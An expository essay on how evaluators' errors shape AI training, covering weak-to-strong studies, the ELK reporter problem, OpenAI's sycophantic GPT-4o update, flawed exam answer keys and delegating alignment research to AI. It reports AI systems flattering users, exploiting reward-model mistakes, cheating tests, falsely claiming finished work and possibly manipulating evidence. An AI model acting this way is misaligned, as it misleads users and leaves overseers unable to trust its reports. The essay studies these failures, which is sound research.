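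The kind of error matters as much as the number. In the example above, the teacher gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. If these errors are random, the student can't predict them, so with enough data it should come close to 90% and recover nearly the whole gap. If they all come from a simple rule, such as always trusting the longer answer, a student that learns the rule scores 70% and recovers nothing. If half come from the rule, the student repeats those 150 errors, and getting 90% of the other 850 questions right would bring it to 76.5%, recovering about a third of the gap. In a synthetic test by Burns and colleagues, students largely overcame random errors but learned to reproduce errors that were easy for them to represent.

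"Weak-to-Strong Generalization", which tests strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, cautions that human errors may be easier to imitate than a weak model's, because language models learn from text full of human judgements. That text may also make the paper's tests too easy, since it contains people's correct answers to many similar questions, whereas a future system might have to report things that nobody has written down.

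### Training without human labels

If the useful knowledge is already in the model, developers might not need evaluators' labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training examples. Their method searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = weight × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

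For example, two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be correct, so labelling both correct counts as a contradiction. The method starts with a few random labels, adds and revises labels one at a time, and mostly keeps changes that raise the score. The researchers then train the model on the result.

On mathematics questions and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, models trained this way did about as well as models trained on correct labels. They were better at judging how helpful and harmless replies were than models trained on crowd-workers' labels. An assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained with a reward model that used no human labels, also beat a version trained with human supervision.

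The TruthfulQA result is direct evidence that a model can avoid errors that many people share. But other people have corrected those misconceptions in writing, so the model's training data probably included the corrections as well as the mistakes. Consistency alone can't distinguish true beliefs from coherent false ones, so the researchers needed correct answers to confirm that their method had found the truth. The method also fails when the model doesn't already have a clear concept of what developers want. When the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance.

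### Reporting the truth or predicting the evaluator

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the underlying problem with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may be able to predict this in detail, but the people watching would think the diamond was safe.

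Developers want to ask the system whether the diamond is really there, so they train a "reporter" on examples that people have labelled. The reporter is a part of the system that answers questions using the system's internal knowledge. It could learn to translate that knowledge into plain language, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would say. These two approaches give different answers only where people are wrong, which is where developers most need the truth.

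Suppose people label 1,000 examples and get 10 of them wrong. A reporter that gives the true answer matches 990 labels, while one that predicts what people would say matches all 1,000, so the mistaken labels favour the second reporter. If developers find and remove those 10 examples, both reporters match all 990 that remain. Adding more examples that people label correctly wouldn't distinguish between them, because both reporters would match those too.

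Training then tends to produce whichever reporter is easier to find. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the truthful reporter and looked for a situation in which each would fail. Developers could give evaluators AI help so that they label harder cases correctly, but a reporter could then learn to predict what people with that help would say. Developers could penalise slow reporters, since imitating a person's reasoning takes a lot of computation, but translating the system's knowledge into human concepts might take even more. These counterexamples show that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work, but not how often training would produce the wrong reporter in practice.

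The weak-to-strong experiments are a rough test of that. A student that learned only to predict its teacher's labels would recover none of the gap, so recovering half of it suggests that pretrained models often favour the correct answer over the teacher's mistake on questions they can answer. Students recovered 10% when predicting people's preferences, which suggests that this tendency can be weak.

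### Are evaluators' errors regular enough to learn?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the field's approach to AI safety, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human evaluators make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the most accurate predictions of their ratings reproduce those errors. A system that perfectly learned and maximised the ratings would therefore seek out whatever triggers the errors. He expected a sufficiently powerful system of this kind to kill everyone.

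The digit experiments, in which networks tolerated enormous amounts of label noise, give limited support to the idea that biased ratings might reduce performance only a little. Most of that noise was random, while Yudkowsky's argument is about errors that follow a pattern. Egashira and colleagues' experiments are more relevant because they tested both kinds of error. Their faulty answer-checkers did lasting damage when they systematically approved wrong answers, but not when their errors were moderate and random.

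The sycophancy research also supports the claim that some human errors are systematic. A simple statistical model could partly predict people's choices from whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, and reward models learned a similar preference. But this research is far from showing that evaluators' errors are as predictable as Yudkowsky suggests, because the preference for matching replies is modest and reverses in some data.

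His conclusion also depends on training that perfectly maximises ratings. Actual training starts from a model with broad knowledge and usually penalises it for moving far from its starting point, which limits the search for errors to exploit. Critics point out that a model trained on much of the internet has also been trained on a lot of text about how people are fooled, so it may not have to move far to exploit them. The weak-to-strong and programming experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. Prior knowledge helped students overcome their teachers' errors, but it didn't stop a pretrained model from learning to write faulty programs that looked correct.

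*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) tested the effect of further optimisation by weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell, as the summarising model began to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers could detect this because people could recognise a bad summary. If the model had been exploiting the evaluators' own mistakes, their ratings could have kept rising too, as approval did in the programming experiment.

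## What deployed systems and audited datasets show

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. Users had liked the new version in tests, but it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

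### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that flattery lowers a reply's score on the primary signal by 1 point and raises its score on users' clicks by 2. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises the total by 0.2, so training begins to encourage it even though its effect on each score is the same.

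The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight they had given to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

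Before release, OpenAI ran the model through its standard tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but no test required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the model seemed to like it and, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back every day.

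Some of the staff who tried the model by hand thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI says these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking and, according to three employees, had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means only that nobody raised the problem in the formal review.

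OpenAI therefore had to weigh favorable test results against the impressions of a few testers. It launched the model because users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The user data was weaker evidence than it seemed because training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up clicks, and the A/B test also counted those clicks as a measure of success. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well on both. The standard tests depended less on users' approval, but they could only find problems that somebody had already thought to measure.

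### What the clicks reveal about users' beliefs

A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering reply may believe the flattery, and so base her feedback on a false belief. She may also recognize the flattery and enjoy it anyway, or find the reply helpful now but regret it a month later, after following its advice. The click is the same each time, so the case does not establish that people were mistaken about what they were rating.

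OpenAI leaned towards the third explanation when it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Later events suggest the second explanation also contributed. After OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

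They also describe people who did come to believe false things. For example, ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. But they don't say how he rated the replies, or that this update was responsible. OpenAI replaced the update with its March version. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have been including that version when he complained that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic.

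Ordinary users could recognise this fault, and they began complaining right away. One user demonstrated the problem by asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. If the update had made the model's mistakes harder to spot, it might have produced equally good test results without any complaints.

### Confident wording and factual errors

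Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether people miss errors because of how an answer sounds. They gave language models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive when summarising news articles, describing products and answering how-to questions. To identify missed errors, they compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own.

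Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused to help.

| Hidden instruction about tone | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
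| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking is the reverse of the researchers'. The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. If developers had used the crowdworkers' reports to train a model to be accurate, they would have rewarded the assertive style. Collecting more reports would not have helped, because the crowdworkers' mistakes favoured assertive answers.

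Hosking and colleagues checked only about 60 answers per style themselves, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. That is too few to be sure whether the assertive instruction made the models less accurate. The gap between the two groups of judges is much larger, although the researchers concede that their own judgements may be biased. Cautious answers probably contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

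Crowdworkers had to look for seven kinds of error in each answer, and the instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour across the experiments, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. Workers in a hurry have to choose which claims to look up, and a confident tone may make them less suspicious.

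In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that a bad impression of an answer on one criterion can also lower its ratings on others. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different request. Being irrelevant doesn't make an answer's facts wrong, but crowdworkers reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers.

This experiment also compared the error reports with overall quality ratings from a separate group of people. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less, so training a model on overall ratings would discourage refusals more than factual errors. People agreed fairly well about which answers contained factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), but people can easily agree when most of them miss the same errors.

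Assertive answers also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise the ratings, or good answers may come across as more assertive. They found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models that people rated equally good. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

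The models are from 2023, so these error rates are weak evidence about current systems. Evaluators' tendency to judge by style may be more lasting. The Chatbot Arena votes that favoured agreement even with invalid moral or interpersonal claims are some evidence for this, but they don't show whether confident wording still hides factual errors.

### Wrong answers in an exam written by experts

An assertive tone should not affect grading against an answer key, because an expert writes down the correct answer in advance and a program compares the model's answer with it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, as well as co-authorship of the paper.

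Contributors first had to show that leading language models failed their question. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve the question, and organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection. Contributors also had to supply a detailed solution.

The first step was meant to make the exam difficult, but it also favoured questions with wrong answer keys. If a contributor makes a mistake and the models answer correctly, the software records that the models have failed, and the question goes through. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 led to questions that defeated the models. Suppose for simplicity that there were 70,000 separate questions, that 5% had a wrong key, and that all of those passed. Wrong keys would then make up 27% of the questions that went to the reviewers:

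(0.05 × 70,000) / 13,000 ≈ 0.27

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on an audit by FutureHouse, a research laboratory, which used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's biology and chemistry answers with published literature. FutureHouse judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. The exam's own reviewers had to remove such mistakes from questions chosen to be hard, but according to the article, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The 29% figure covers only two subjects, so it can't stand for the whole exam, and it includes misleading answers that aren't necessarily wrong.

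In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts assessed each question, its answer and its solution. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, which flagged cases where the models strongly disagreed with the answer key. Reviewers at Alibaba, where the researchers work, then decided on each question.

The researchers accepted 668 questions as they stood, found repairable flaws in another 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. The nearly three quarters they did not accept as written did not necessarily have wrong answers, since some flaws were missing assumptions or confusing notation. The researchers attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. As a precaution, they left questions from fields with weaker standards of proof among the unsettled ones.

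Eight leading models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30–40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. The original exam had therefore understated their abilities. The improvement doesn't prove that every correction was right, because the reviewers used AI answers as evidence, and wrongly deferring to those answers would also have raised the scores.

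Wrong answer keys also make a model look more overconfident than it is, because it loses credit for correct answers it was confident in. But they could explain only part of the overconfidence that Phan and colleagues found. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the original exam, with a calibration error of 89%. Even if a quarter of the keys had been wrong and GPT-4o had answered all of those questions correctly, it would have scored only about 28%.

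### Why audits of selected questions find more errors

Using AI models to choose which answers to check makes an audit much more efficient. Suppose an exam's answer key is wrong on 100 of its 1,000 questions, and a model's answers match 70% of the correct entries and 5% of the wrong ones. The model's answers will differ from the key on 270 questions where the key is correct and 95 where it is wrong. An auditor who checks only these 365 questions can find 95 of the 100 mistakes, much as OpenAI's code critic helped reviewers find bugs they would have missed.

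An auditor who concentrates on questions models often fail should not report the result as the exam's error rate. In this example, 26% of the questions she checked had wrong answers in the key, compared with 10% of the whole exam. To estimate the overall rate, she would also have to check a random sample.

The auditor would also miss the five wrong keys that the model agreed with. People and AI share these mistakes, perhaps because both learned them from the same books. If she checked a random sample, she would catch them only if she didn't share the mistake.

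### Answer keys and tests as rewards

Developers also use answer keys and software tests to train models. A program rewards each output that matches the key or passes the tests. No person judges individual outputs, so the reward doesn't depend on whether an evaluator is tired, hurried or swayed by a confident tone. But someone still has to write the key or the tests, and any mistakes they make become part of the reward.

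Suppose 20% of people believe that 91 is prime. If many different people judge a model's answers about 91, about four out of five will be right, and a majority vote will correct the rest. If one person writes an answer key instead, there is a 20% chance that the key will be wrong every time. The average error rate before voting is the same in both cases, but grading more answers with a wrong key won't correct it.

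An answer key with a wrong answer rejects the correct answer and rewards the mistaken one. On a single difficult question, the damage may be small, because a model will rarely give the same wrong answer as the key and will mostly learn nothing. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the lasting damage came from checkers that approved wrong answers in a pattern the model could learn.

One mistake can create such a pattern if it affects many questions. *VeRA* (2026) describes a method that generates new versions of mathematics problems and computes their answers with a program. Versions in the same family share one program, so a mistake in it could affect all of them.

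An audit provides weaker evidence when its questions share a source. The researchers checked 220 newly generated or restated questions and found no errors. If the 209 generated questions were independent, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true error rate was at most 1.4%. Counting each of the 149 question families only once raises this limit to 2.0%. If all 209 questions had come from one program, checking them all might have revealed little more than checking one.

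Tests can also be correct but check too little. For example, Wen and colleagues used two easy tests as a reward for programming. OpenAI's standard tests had the same limitation when a sycophantic model scored well on them.

### Repairing a written check

Other people can examine a written check, which is a large advantage over a person's rating. FutureHouse and Zhai and colleagues could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its organisers had published the questions, answers and solutions. An auditor of thumbs-up clicks would have nothing comparable to inspect.

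Developers can also correct a written check once and use it to rescore everything they have kept. *VeRA* reports an audit of 2,299 candidates for harder versions of problems, of which 1,733 passed at first and another 454 passed after repairs. The researchers fixed each error at its source, so a corrected answer program would give the right answers for the whole family of problems. But if a thousand evaluators share a false belief, someone has to correct each of them, and still can't tell which of their old ratings depended on it.

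After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests to its release process to guard against sycophancy, a fault people had already recognised. It also committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good, which gives people a chance to act on faults they can't yet measure.

Fixing a faulty check doesn't fix a model already trained on it, so developers would have to retrain the model. Fixing the check also requires someone who knows the right answer. Zhai and colleagues could not settle 689 questions, and they recorded why each was uncertain and what kind of specialist might resolve it. Some of these questions depend on unusual assumptions, and experts disagree on others.

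## Delegating research that the evaluator does not understand

The disputed exam questions can wait until a specialist settles them, but mistakes in alignment research may do harm before anyone finds them. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Some developers hope to hand much of it to AI systems, which could work faster and in greater numbers than people. But flawed research could lead a company to release a dangerous system believing it is safe, and the first clear sign of the mistake might be a disaster. Evaluators would therefore have to recognise good research before seeing what happens when a company relies on it.

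### The client who wants seven perpendicular lines

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (John Wentworth, 2023) illustrates the problem with a comic sketch called "The Expert". A client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert explains that this is impossible because no third line on a flat sheet can be perpendicular to two lines that already cross at right angles, and green ink doesn't make red lines. The client still concludes that the job is possible in principle.

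Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that people who delegate alignment research to AI would be in the position of a client who brings an expert a problem she doesn't understand. Such a client may ask for something incoherent. A well-meaning expert might ignore the nonsense and guess wrong about what she needs. A less scrupulous one might deliver something that looks right and hide its faults. Or the client and the expert might each wrongly think they have understood the other.

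He considers the sketch too optimistic, because in it the client has already found a real expert. It takes some expertise to tell an expert from a charlatan, or from someone confident and clueless. Developers training an AI system face the same difficulty when they choose which behaviour to reward. If they can't tell expert writing on alignment from inexpert writing, they can't reliably reinforce the expert writing.

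In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it just proposed. The model produces whatever text would typically follow such a question, which has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. A colleague inspects the model's internal activity and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. Developers now train models to answer questions rather than just continue text, so this exact mistake is dated. Wentworth thought at least 30% of the people hoping to delegate alignment research would spot it anyway, and he expected real mistakes to be subtler.

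Developers normally improve a system by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. The boss in the example doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, so she can't fix it. Wentworth concludes that repeated attempts can't solve the problem.

Better interfaces could prevent some mistakes. Wentworth retells a story about pilots who kept retracting their landing gear by accident because its lever was identical to the one for the wing flaps. Attaching a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever solved the problem. But the designer of such an interface has to know which mistakes to prevent, and so needs the expertise the client lacks. Wentworth's main advice is therefore that people who hope to delegate alignment research should learn more about alignment themselves. Partial knowledge would help, since a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to ask what the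 model's answer meant.

### Whether buyers notice a bad air conditioner

How worrying this is depends partly on how often people overlook serious faults. In 2022, Wentworth and Paul Christiano argued about how often this happens, using portable air conditioners as an example (Wentworth, 2022, *Preregistration*).

Some portable air conditioners have a single hose, which blows hot air out of the window. Warm air from outside then leaks into the house to replace it. A second hose avoids this by bringing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. Wentworth claimed that Amazon's top-rated model had a serious flaw that buyers missed, because they felt the cold air coming from the machine and didn't blame the machine for warm air entering elsewhere.

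Christiano thought the flaw was much smaller, citing official efficiency ratings and a comparison by the review site The Wirecutter. Wentworth found weaknesses in both. The Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine, and the official ratings gave 80% of the weight to conditions in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the room.

Wentworth decided to test his own air conditioner with and without a second, cardboard hose. Christiano expected the second hose to increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by 33–43%. Wentworth was about 90% sure the increase would be at least 50%, and his best guess was that the difference would double.

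Both were wrong. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports increases of 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. But Wentworth found that the room stayed 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors when the machine was off, so much of the difference he had measured wasn't due to the machine. When he compared indoor temperatures with the machine on and off, he calculated that on the high setting it cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, roughly the doubling he had expected.

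He chose this analysis after seeing the results, and warned readers to be suspicious of it for that reason. If one instead subtracts 13.1°F from each difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, the second hose improves cooling by 63% on the high setting and 28% on the low one. The experiment therefore suggests that the second hose helps, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

Even if a second hose helped a lot, buyers of single-hose machines might not be making a mistake. A commenter who had designed consumer products pointed out that the single-hose machine had made the room comfortably cool, and that people who want two hoses can already buy them. Wentworth answered that a hose costs about $20, which he thought buyers would gladly pay if they understood the difference. He also admitted that he had picked an example that favoured his view, so we would learn little about how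 common such faults are even if he won the argument.

For delegated research, it may matter more that Wentworth and Christiano both accepted a measure that did not capture what they cared about. They found out within a day of testing, because Wentworth could read the thermometers and switch off the machine. A researcher who picks the wrong measure of whether a powerful AI system is safe may have no such control.

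### Whether checking is easier than producing

The usual reply to Wentworth is that people can recognise good work they couldn't have produced. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike explains the reasoning behind AI critics, which is that a programmer can confirm a bug much more easily than she can find one. This works as long as she recognises a bug when she sees it.

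Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, makes the same point about ideas in a review of Wentworth's essay, arguing that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, she says, someone who solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution, and open debate would be useless. She doesn't think either is true. An AI system could also learn to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, which would reduce misunderstandings.

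Kosoy sees two problems with delegating alignment research to AI systems. Developers would have to train the system on subjects where they can judge its explanations, and couldn't tell whether the training carried over to alignment research. A reckless company might also follow a reckless plan that its AI system suggested. She thinks delegation could somewhat help people who move one step at a time and have strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

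People often support the claim that checking is easier than solving with mathematical examples such as sudoku, where checking a filled-in grid takes little time but solving the puzzle can take much longer. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a commenter quotes the objection that this intuition comes from problems in NP, which are defined as those whose solutions can be checked quickly. For some other problems, checking is harder. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will.

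An evaluator can reject any program she can't check and ask for a simpler one. This is a good strategy if she knows which programs she can't check. A confused evaluator may not know, and one with a false belief may see no reason to ask for a simpler program.

Wentworth suggests in the same 2024 essay that he and Christiano differ mainly because Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally "easy". Some commenters thought this misrepresented Christiano, because checking can be hard and still be easier than producing. People delegate work all the time for this reason. A refrigerator may have faults its owner never discovers, but she would build a far worse one herself.

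A reviewer may find checking plans much easier than writing them and still approve too many bad ones. Suppose half of an AI system's safety plans are sound, and a reviewer who could almost never write a sound plan herself approves every sound one and rejects 60% of the unsound ones. Out of every 100 plans, she approves 50 sound ones and 20 unsound ones, so 29% of the plans she approves are unsound. Asking for another plan after each rejection doesn't change that percentage, and training the system on her approvals could raise it. An error rate of 29% might be tolerable for refrigerators, but not for a plan that has to work the first time.

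Delegation in ordinary life also depends on someone other than the buyer being able to recognise a good result. A patient can't judge surgical technique, but other surgeons can, and hospitals can count how many patients recover. In alignment, even experts disagree about which existing research is good.

### Beginning with research that experiments can test

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that delegation should begin where results are easiest to check. Some alignment research tries to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its users. Some resembles ordinary science, in which researchers may disagree about an experiment but can run another. The rest is conceptual, such as a plan for controlling systems far more capable than any that exist. People can evaluate this research, like much of philosophy, only by thinking and arguing.

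Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating empirical science and mathematics, and a much weaker one with conceptual work. He proposes automating empirical research first and using large amounts of it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For instance, AI systems could run many experiments on debate or on how to read a model's internal activity.

Developers could also study how well a model's abilities carry over to harder problems. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. Developers could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that the model will also do well at level 3.

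The test works only if evaluators can recognise correct answers at level 2. Even then, it can't distinguish a model that has learned to be right from one that has learned to convince its evaluators if, at the first two levels, the correct answers are also the convincing ones. Carlsmith notes that the test would also fail if the model deliberately manipulated the evidence.

A further difficulty with conceptual work is that people have nothing specific to check when an AI reviewer says a safety plan overlooks nothing. When the reviewer names a particular danger, they can often see whether the plan overlooks it.

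Christiano is more hopeful than Wentworth that developers will have failures to learn from. He has argued that researchers can almost certainly reproduce reward hacking safely in the laboratory and measure whether a remedy works. He gives better than even odds that they could study deceptive systems the same way, if such systems become a problem. But somebody would have to judge whether the laboratory version was close enough to the real danger.

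Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers without relying on major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. He accepts that judging the risk from the combined evidence will remain partly conceptual.

### Mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at AISI, argues that this last judgement could go badly wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage the research. It distinguishes fuzzy tasks from crisp ones, where experts can verify success, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The danger comes from fuzzy tasks on which people make systematic errors.

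Judging how well a test predicts a system's future behaviour may be one of these tasks. Developers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. They rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to decide how far the results apply to the powerful system. Even in work that looks well defined, such as searching for bad behaviour, an AI agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up each test and how to present what it finds.

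Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. But an error in alignment research could cause irreversible harm before anyone corrected it. Reviewers would also not see results soon enough to learn when to doubt their own judgement.

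Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find than human researchers' mistakes. Training a system on reviewers' approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a system's papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers can find 80. If training eliminates those 80, the papers improve, but reviewers will find nothing wrong with papers that still contain 20 errors.

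AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested for scheming. The volume of AI research could also make reviewers hurry.

Many AI errors are still easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. A reviewer who knows the task is impossible can tell that a claim of success is false, but this is harder when she doesn't know what a correct result would look like.

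### Five studies with the same flaw

Research can also mislead when reviewers overlook a connection between studies. Suppose an AI system is unsafe, and each of five studies has a 20% chance of wrongly finding it safe. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five do so is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

If the errors all come from one flaw, such as a test that the system can recognise, the studies are right or wrong together. The probability of false assurance is then 20%, more than 600 times as high.

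A shared flaw can cause most of the harm even when it is much less likely. In the middle column below, there is a 5% chance of a flaw that misleads every study. Without such a flaw, the studies err independently, at a rate that keeps each study's total chance of error at 20%.

| Number of studies | Independent errors | 5% chance of a shared flaw | One shared flaw causes every error |
|---|---|---|---|
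| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 20% |
| 20 | Practically 0% | 5.0% | 20% |

After five studies, more research of the same kind barely helps in the middle column. A twentieth reassuring study provides almost no evidence about the shared flaw, even though it may look impressive.

Suppose developers initially think the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the studies always find a safe system safe. After five reassuring results, the chance that it is unsafe should be about one in 3,000 if the errors are independent, but one in six if they all come from one flaw. Developers who assumed independence would be badly overconfident even if they had assessed each study correctly.

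Shared flaws can come from the AI researchers, which may be copies of one model, from the people who review their work, or from a common assumption. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI systems acquire their characters. Reading only a few important papers would simplify the problem, but if an AI system picks them, people have to trust its choice.

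Debate and similar methods don't yet solve this. They break a question into smaller ones, but some of those remain fuzzy, and the methods offer no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Irving's rules for tolerating a small fraction of errors still require someone to estimate that fraction.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI system distil a large body of research into a few new studies that people could examine closely. Developers would score these studies by how well another system could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read, but a distillation that preserved the original conclusions could also preserve their shared mistakes.

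### AI research that experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how research by AI agents fares with reviewers who know the subject unusually well. The research questions came from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed in ways that could mislead a model.

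An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 for its own model use and separate credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's two papers and scored one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. They began with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up on them early and settled for negative results. In one case, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

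AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the project, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. This is some evidence that checking research is easier than producing it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The agents also used the criticism poorly, adding caveats instead of rethinking the research and giving too much weight to the most lenient reviewer.

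Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to disguise weak results, so their experiment shows experts recognising mediocre but mostly honest work on questions they had studied for months. It doesn't test the situation of Wentworth's client, who lacks that knowledge and might be given work that training has made more convincing.

Ordinary expert review is less dependable. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Adding reviewers could average out some of this disagreement, but it would not correct a misconception common to the field.

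Two papers are also a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approaches. The project's leaders disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, though newer models may do better.

### Automated research with a score to improve

Automated researchers did much better when they had a clear target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known problems in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate program.

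Each problem had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on even one benchmark scored zero overall. Methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities didn't count.

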